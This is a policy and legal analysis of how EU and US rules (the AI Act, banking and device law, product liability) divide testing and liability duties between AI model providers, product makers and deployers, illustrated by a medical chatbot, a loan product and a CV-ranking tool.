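A bank that complies with the internal governance rules in EU financial law automatically meets some of its duties under the AI Act. A device maker can combine its work under the Act and device law, but must still meet each of the Act's duties.

How much this helps depends on whether the bank built the loan product or bought it. Under the Act, a bank that builds its own is the provider of a high-risk system. Following its financial governance rules meets most of the Act's requirements for a quality system, but not those on risk management, monitoring after release and reporting serious incidents. It can keep the technical documents and logs the Act requires with the records it already keeps under financial law. A bank that buys the product has fewer duties, and following its governance rules meets the Act's monitoring requirement for deployers. The company that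 sold the product can't use these provisions unless it is also a regulated financial institution.

This saves paperwork, but it could let a bank substitute one test for another. Governance rules exist largely to keep banks sound, so a supervisor might be satisfied with a bank that monitors the loan product through defaults alone. But defaults don't show which applicants the bank wrongly refused, and the AI Act treats credit scoring as high-risk mainly because of what a refusal does to the applicant. A supervisor who accepts governance rules in place of the Act's monitoring should at least check that the bank looks at refusals as well as defaults.

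The Act partly makes up for this by requiring banks that use AI for credit scoring to assess its effect on people's fundamental rights before they start using it. EU data protection law often requires a similar assessment of the same product. Under the Omnibus, a bank can cite or copy the relevant parts of its data protection assessment in its fundamental rights assessment. The bank avoids repeating paperwork but still has to answer all the same questions.

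Banks should also mostly deal with supervisors they already know. The Omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office sole authority over many systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, but according to Cuatrecasas it excludes systems used by financial institutions that are subject to sector rules. National financial supervisors will normally enforce the Act for those systems.

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which helps coordinate bank supervision across the EU, compared the AI Act with banking and payments law in November 2025. It focused on credit scoring and found no significant contradictions. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *AI regulation in financial services* cautions that this finding doesn't mean the two sets of rules fit together smoothly.

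The EBA's finding is reassuring only about contradictions, where a bank can't obey both laws, for example because one requires it to keep a log that the other requires it to delete. Laws that don't contradict each other can still require a bank to do the same test twice. They can also require different tests, so a bank that satisfies its supervisor may still have work to do under the Act.

### Crosswalks and matching words

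Firms that follow several frameworks often use a crosswalk, a table that matches each requirement in one framework with its nearest equivalent in another. For example, NIST and Singapore's government published a crosswalk in 2023 for NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and AI Verify, a Singaporean testing framework.

A crosswalk is a good way to avoid repeated paperwork. Suppose a US bank tests its loan product on 1,500 files whose contents it already knows. The result is relevant to NIST's advice to compare output with known ground truth, to the bank's own validation policy and probably to several of the Treasury's 230 control objectives. With a crosswalk, the bank can file one dated result and refer to it from each list. It can also see which requirements have no match and so need new work.

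Crosswalks are less reliable when they match requirements by a shared word. "Validation" is the worst case, because banks and employers already use it differently, and the AI Act defines "validation data" as data that developers use to evaluate a trained system and adjust its settings (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). If the maker of the loan product tuned it on 1,500 files, a good score on those files cannot replace a bank's independent validation, because the maker chose the settings that did best on them.

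"Traceability" also means different things in the two laws. In device law it mainly means being able to find every copy of a faulty product, while in the AI Act it also means being able to reconstruct what the system did. If the chatbot skipped a page, device records could help the company find every hospital that uses that version, but it would need the logs to find out what the chatbot told the woman with chest pain.

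Terms for people can also be confused. MDCG warns that a "user" in device law is not the same as a "deployer" in the AI Act. The woman with chest pain is a user, because device law includes lay people, but the hospital is the deployer. A company that equated the two terms might write one set of instructions for the hospital's managers and assume it also covered what patients need to know.

Errors also build up when firms link crosswalks. If a requirement in one framework partly matches one in a second, and that one partly matches one in a third, the first and third may have nothing in common. A bank that uses NIST's framework as a bridge between US and EU rules should check each match against the original texts.

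A more useful crosswalk would have three extra columns: whom each requirement protects, who must do the test, and what result counts as a pass. For the chatbot's 1,000 emergency records, one row would list a minimum of 95% for all patients, and another would list a comparison between original and translated records. The company could use the same test run for both rows, but the table would make clear that reaching 95% meets only the first requirement.

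## Ways to divide duties between provider and deployer

Someone has to decide who must run each test before a crosswalk can record it. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides duties according to control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. A person harmed by a product must also be able to get a remedy from the firm that has the duty. In practice, the questions that matter most are who can see the risk, who can reduce it at the lowest cost, who profits from the product, and whom the injured person can claim against.

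### Where the four tests disagree

Recognising a risk can require facts that the provider and deployer hold separately. The provider may know that its model skips pages in scanned documents with tables, and a hospital using the model may know that most of its older patients' records are scans. Someone would need both facts to see that those patients are at risk. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that deployers are often smaller and less technically capable than the developers whose models they customise.

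The cheapest precaution depends on how many companies build on the model. Suppose the provider could fix the fault for $2 million, and each product maker could add software that counts pages for $10,000. If 40 companies make products that read long documents, their page counters would cost $400,000, much less than fixing the model. If 1,000 companies do, the counters would cost $10 million, and the provider should fix the model. But each product maker considers only its own $10,000 cost, and the provider gains nothing by saving its customers that money unless they would pay more for a better model.

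*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) bases its answer on the economic analysis of accident law, in which liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost. If several parties can each reduce it, exempting one of them from liability gives that party too little reason to take care. So even if the provider corrects the model, the health company should keep a fixed rule that sends people with chest pain to emergency care, because the rule also protects patients from faults that nobody has found yet.

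Profit is harder to use as a basis for dividing duties. On one loan file, the provider might earn ten cents and the product maker $2, while the bank might save $30 in staff time. The bank gains most from that file, but the provider may earn more from the model in a year than any one bank saves. Profit is a reasonable guide to who should help pay for harm. It is a poor way to decide who should run tests, because a firm can make a lot of money from a product it knows little about.

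Under the last test, the duty usually falls to the deployer. The borrower can complain to the bank and the job applicant to the employer, and *Mobley v. Workday* may allow claims against software vendors. Neither has a contract with the model's provider, and they probably don't know which company it is. If only the provider had a duty to prevent skipped pages, the borrower would have to pursue that company.

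### Liability when several firms contributed

Contracts can divide a loss between firms, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that they do not divide it for the person harmed. It also calls it unfair that the employee who approves the last step is exposed while the designer of the component that caused the error is not. The bank might discipline its loan officer for a refusal caused by the product maker's software, which never passed a page to the model.

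One option is to let the injured person sue any business that helped bring a defective product to market, and leave the businesses to divide the damages among themselves. *AI and Consumer Rights in India* (2026), which considers whether a bank or the company that built its model should be liable for harm, suggests that this American doctrine could be useful for AI.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive also extends strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, to the makers of defective components and software. The directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. The family of the woman with chest pain could therefore bring a claim under it, but the borrower and the job applicant could not.

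*Law at the Speed of AI* would assign liability for each layer of a system to whoever controls that layer. This is fair to the firms, but the family could have to find out which layer lost the page. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) suggests a way around this, based on the US Superfund law for cleaning up polluted sites. Each firm that contributed would owe a share unless it could show otherwise, so the burden of proof would fall on the companies that hold the logs. It would also reduce the developer's liability if a customer had removed the model's safeguards. It cites the US fund for vaccine injuries, which pays about 60% of its awards through settlements that make no finding on whether the vaccine caused the injury.

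Liability of this kind might discourage providers from serving hospitals at all, or lead them to charge more for it. It also comes too late for the woman with chest pain. Lawmakers can assign duties before any harm occurs in four main ways:

- rules on uses only
- rules on the model as well
- sector versions of a common set of requirements
- evidence that the provider produces once and product makers reuse, under the supervision of each sector's regulator

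### Rules on uses only

Wang and colleagues favour regulating uses, with rules on models as a last resort, and the White House's framework leans towards the same approach. The researcher Anton Leicht reaches a similar conclusion for countries with no leading AI developer of their own. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports his argument that these countries can achieve most by governing how organisations deploy models, because they have little power over how foreign companies build them.

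CERRE (2025) adds a technical reason to doubt thresholds for computing power: developers can make small specialised models very capable. With AI agents, much of the risk depends on what the deployer allows the agent to do.

This arrangement is the simplest for the borrower, who deals with one bank that is responsible for the whole decision. But the bank may be unable to do what the law requires. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cites evidence that software providers have sometimes shifted risk management onto users, which works badly when the users lack practical control. Under use-only rules, 1,000 product makers might each search for a fault the provider already knew about.

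Rules that govern only how a model is used also miss dangers that aren't specific to any sector, because, as Schwab and colleagues observe, a model acquires its capabilities in training and every product built on it inherits them.

### Rules on the model as well

In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) assume that governments will regulate the developers of powerful models, and ask what to do about "downstream developers", the firms that modify those models. These firms include most product makers, since the term covers any company that fine-tunes a model or builds software around it. A downstream developer can make a model more dangerous on purpose or by accident, for example by overriding the training that makes it refuse to give advice on chemical weapons.

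They compare three responses. Governments could regulate downstream developers directly, for example by making them test a modified model for new dangerous capabilities. But there are a great many of these developers, from individuals to large corporations, and they may lack the information to run the tests. Governments could instead require the original developer to limit risky modifications. That developer usually has more money and expertise, but it can't predict every modification and might respond by forbidding useful ones. Third, governments could issue voluntary guidance and clarify how existing liability law applies, which costs least but may not be enough.

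Williams and colleagues recommend guidance now, some duties on original developers to reduce the risks of modification, and direct rules for downstream developers only if those firms can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. This order makes sense for weapons and cyberattacks, their main concerns. It fits hiring less well, because even an unmodified model can rank applicants unfairly, so someone has to check the ranking product even if nobody has changed the model.

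The EU's AI Act regulates both AI models and their uses, so it needs a way to assign duties when a product changes hands or purpose.

### How an employer can become a provider under Article 25

The Act also uses "provider" for the firm responsible for a finished system, so "system provider" is a clearer name for that role. Under Article 25, another firm can become the system provider of a high-risk system by putting its own name on the system, substantially modifying it, or changing the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

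The previous system provider then loses that role for the system in question but must help its successor. The July 2026 amendments spelled out what this can include, as the European Commission's updated text shows:

- technical documentation good enough to assess compliance
- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted access for testing and validation

A firm worried about skipped pages would want the second item, but the form that model providers fill in under the EU's code of practice has no box for it.

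In hiring, the company that built the CV-ranking tool is ordinarily the system provider, and the employer is only a deployer. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a retailer that buys a product its vendor has assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer's staff then use it to choose employees for promotion, feed it attendance records and performance reviews, and add a feature that analyses videos of candidates. These changes would probably make the retailer the system provider and require it to carry out a new assessment.

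The legal test is whether the change was foreseen in the original assessment and, if it wasn't, whether it affects compliance or alters the assessed purpose. Schnurr gives harder examples. The retailer might use the product for all its vacancies, or use the vendor's own settings to lower the cut-off for its shortlist. The vendor might replace the underlying language model with a newer one.

Moving the cut-off can decide whether a ranking passes the four-fifths rule, so regulators shouldn't treat such a change as trivial. But requiring a new assessment every time an employer interviews ten more people would be absurd. The vendor could avoid repeat assessments by testing a range of cut-offs at the start, so that later changes within that range were foreseen. Schnurr notes that vendors can choose strategically how broad to make the first assessment. A narrow one is cheaper for the vendor but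 makes its customers more likely to become system providers by accident.

Suppose an employer gives all its staff a general AI assistant, and recruiters first use it to summarise CVs, then to compare candidates' skills and degrees. Schnurr finds it unclear when this becomes a high-risk use. A low threshold would turn many ordinary employers into system providers, but a high one would miss harm to applicants. A recruiter may reject an applicant because a summary left out one of her jobs, even if the assistant never ranked anyone.

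### Terms of use that forbid hiring

Article 25 makes a large exception for an original system provider that has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Such a provider doesn't have to help a firm that does so anyway.

Suppose a chatbot's terms forbid using it to rank job applicants, and an employer does so anyway. The employer becomes the system provider of a high-risk hiring system and has probably also broken its contract. It must show that the system is accurate and that it has checked the data for bias, but the chatbot's maker doesn't have to give it documents, a list of known failures or access for testing. An employer that took legal advice would stop, but others would carry on with a system that nobody had properly checked. Their applicants would be worse off than if the chatbot's maker had been obliged to help.

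The exception is fair to a company that really doesn't want its chatbot used for hiring, but it would be much less fair if every company adopted the same clause and then sold to recruiters. The Act's preamble, reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 85*, calls for "a fair sharing of responsibilities" and says that providers of general-purpose systems should cooperate closely with the firms that build on them, unless the Act provides otherwise.

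A separate paragraph requires suppliers of parts to make a written agreement with the system provider. In *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in March that negotiators in the European Parliament wanted to extend cooperation duties to the providers of general-purpose models and to penalise breaches. The final text now names AI models among the parts covered and has no exception for suppliers that forbid high-risk use. Schnurr considers it unclear whether a company that has validly used the first exception could still have duties under this paragraph.

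In CERRE's companion paper on information sharing, Schnurr proposes that suppliers should be able to rule out high-risk uses in their terms. The clause shouldn't protect a supplier that has a contract for such a system and either marketed its model for that use or knew about and accepted it. For example, a provider that forbade use in hiring but advertised to recruiters would have to cooperate with the maker of the CV-ranking system.

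That is a sensible line, but it depends on what the provider knew. A provider with thousands of customers often can't see what those customers are building. The Act doesn't clearly require it to find out, and doesn't appear to require a firm that repurposes a system to tell the original provider. A provider that avoided finding out might therefore do better than one that checked.

Schnurr would also limit these duties to suppliers that have a direct contract with the system provider. If the maker of the CV ranking rents the model through a cloud company, it would ask the cloud company about skipped pages, and the cloud company would ask the model's provider. This saves the maker from tracking down companies it has no dealings with, but the answer will reach it only if every contract in the chain requires it.

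Article 53 separately requires a model provider to give basic documentation to firms that intend to build on the model, whatever the provider's terms forbid.

### When fine-tuning creates a new model provider

A firm that modifies a model could also take on the duties of a model provider. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that the Act doesn't say which modifications create a new model, so the Commission tried to fill the gap with guidelines. In principle, the firm takes on these duties only if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses a one-third threshold for computing power as a proxy for that test.

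Product makers often don't know how much computing power the original training took. According to the law firm Freshfields, a company that can't estimate the figure should use a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

Suppose the maker of the CV ranking fine-tunes a model with 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, on 100,000 CVs. If each CV contains 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words), that makes 200 million tokens. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, so the total is

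6 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10⁸) = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations.

The threshold for a model with systemic risk is about 28,000 times higher, and even the lower threshold is nearly 280 times higher, so the product maker doesn't become a model provider. If it did, its duties would cover only the modification, such as documenting the new training data.

The threshold measures how much computing power went into a change, which can differ greatly from how dangerous the change is. Fine-tuning on an employer's past hiring decisions could make a model reproduce that employer's prejudices, and would take very little computing power. The Act still covers that case, because the product maker must check its hiring system for bias regardless of the computing power used. But there may be no equivalent product duty when someone uses little computing power to remove a model's refusal to help with weapons, so the high threshold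 is a more serious weakness in that case.

### Sector versions of a common base

The third arrangement keeps one set of general requirements and lets each sector's regulator adapt them. NIST designed its framework to work this way, and the Treasury's 230 control objectives for financial firms are the most complete American example. Similarly, Schnurr wants the AI Act applied as uniformly as possible across sectors, with allowance for each sector's existing rules.

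Schwab and colleagues provide the best available evidence on how such sector routes work outside the US and China. They examined twenty jurisdictions with no frontier AI developer, counting the EU as one and including Australia, Brazil, India, Kenya, Singapore and the UK. They searched laws, guidance, strategies and bills published up to July 30, 2026 for provisions on systemic risk, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reports. They found 382 provisions in 101 documents, and only 22% were in binding law.

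Of the rest, the study classifies 55 as enforceable soft law, meaning recommendations from a body with enforcement powers. Four financial documents, from Israel, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the UK, contained 15 of the 55. A fifth, from India, contained none because an advisory committee wrote it.

Schwab and colleagues attribute this to the relationship between a financial regulator and the firms it supervises. The regulator has the firms on its register, talks to them routinely, and issues guidance on harms it already has a mandate to prevent. A bank that ignores the guidance can expect questions at the next meeting, whereas a ministry that publishes advice for the general public has no regular meetings with its audience.

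The explanation is plausible, but the number is weaker evidence for it than it looks, because financial regulators nearly always have enforcement powers. Most of their recommendations therefore count as enforceable under the study's definition, whether or not any bank follows them. The interviews and expert reviews add some support. A reviewer from the Emirates said that a licensed firm that ignores the central bank's guidance risks losing its licence. An interviewee from Chile described a similar effect outside finance, where chatbots on commercial websites began to identify themselves as AI after the consumer agency recommended it.

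Sector reporting routes are also limited by the rules they are based on. A financial supervisor can reach only the firms it supervises, and a model's failure may not have to be reported if it causes no data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction. South Korea's guidelines call for financial companies to report AI incidents that could grow into a systemic risk, which would not cover one borrower wrongly refused a loan. Regulators can change what triggers a report, though. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority tells firms to file one when suspicion arises from the use of generative AI or deepfakes.

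These routes seldom cover the model itself. Of the 97 provisions in sector documents, 25 apply to providers, and only four call for an evaluation of the general-purpose model. None of those four is enforceable. Guidance is also easier to withdraw than a statute. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, withdrew its circular on AI and credit denials.

The sector documents cover nine fields, but employment isn't among them. All eight provisions on health come from Singapore. The study looked only for rules directed at general-purpose AI, so it left out ordinary medical device and discrimination law. Even so, its results suggest that this arrangement would most help the borrower, whose bank already has a supervisor, and least help the job applicant.

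### Evidence the provider produces once

In the fourth arrangement, the provider tests and documents its model once, and every product maker can rely on the results when applying to its own regulator. The FDA's proposed master file is one version. *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, from the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, proposes a voluntary reference repository for general-purpose models.

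CERRE would sort the information by sensitivity. The provider would publish general facts, share test results privately with product makers, and give its most sensitive material to a regulator or a trusted third party. This would spare a provider with 1,000 customers from answering the same question 1,000 times, and it would give small product makers evidence they lack the bargaining power to demand.

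The evidence can mislead if the provider reports only an average. The model might skip a page in one out of 20 scanned documents with tables and in no other documents. An overall rate of one in 500 in the provider's tests would then become one in 40 at a hospital where such scans make up half of all records. For the evidence to be reusable, the provider therefore has to break results down by type of document, and the health company still has to test the chatbot on records like the hospital's.

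Article 25 is also a legal obstacle in the EU because it requires suppliers to help the system provider. CERRE points out that giving information to a regulator instead changes who is owed the duty. A trusted third party could fit within the existing rules if contracts provided for it, because its assurance would still reach the system provider. Using a regulator would require official guidance on when informing the regulator satisfies the supplier's duty.

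### The three cases under each arrangement

The table shows who would be responsible for preventing or catching the skipped page.

| Arrangement | Chest-pain chatbot | Loan recommendation | CV ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on uses only | The health company tests the chatbot, and the hospital watches what happens to patients | The bank has the product validated and gives reasons for refusals | The product maker tests the ranking, and the employer compares outcomes between groups |
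| Rules on the model as well | The same, and the provider tells the health company about known failures | The same, and the provider tells the product maker about known failures | The same, but the provider may escape this duty if its terms forbid hiring |
| Sector versions of a common base | The device regulator decides what the health company must prove | Examiners check the bank's work, but may not cover a nonbank lender | No supervisor checks the ranking before use, so courts and enforcement agencies act afterwards |
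| Evidence produced once | The provider files evidence, and the health company adds tests on medical records | The provider's evidence supports the bank's validation, but the bank still tests loan files | A trusted third party would have to hold the evidence, because no regulator approves hiring tools |

Some duties stay with the deployer however the others are divided. The health company must test its chatbot on medical records, because nobody else decides what the chatbot is for. The bank must explain its refusals and correct its mistakes. The employer must keep records of who applied and who got through, and compare the groups. The four tests give largely the same result for the bank's and the employer's duties. For example, the employer is the only firm that has the records, can count them at little cost, benefits from the hiring and is known to the applicants.

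The main disputes concern the provider, and the first is whether it must disclose known failures to every firm that builds on its model. The case for this duty is strong because the provider already has the information and can share it at almost no cost. A clause forbidding certain uses is a poor reason to withhold the information, since the same warning would help customers whose uses the provider allows.

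It is harder to decide whether the provider must also fix the model. A fix could be the cheapest solution if the fault affects 1,000 product makers but a waste of money if it affects 40, and a new version might introduce other errors. A rule could require the provider to investigate once enough customers report the same fault, and then to repair it or tell them how to work around it.

Who pays for harm is the least settled question. In the EU, the patient's family may soon be able to claim from the maker of a defective component without proving negligence. The borrower and the job applicant will still have to rely on credit, data protection and discrimination law, under which their claims are mostly against the bank and the employer. Those firms can recover money from the provider only if their contracts, or the product maker's, allow it.
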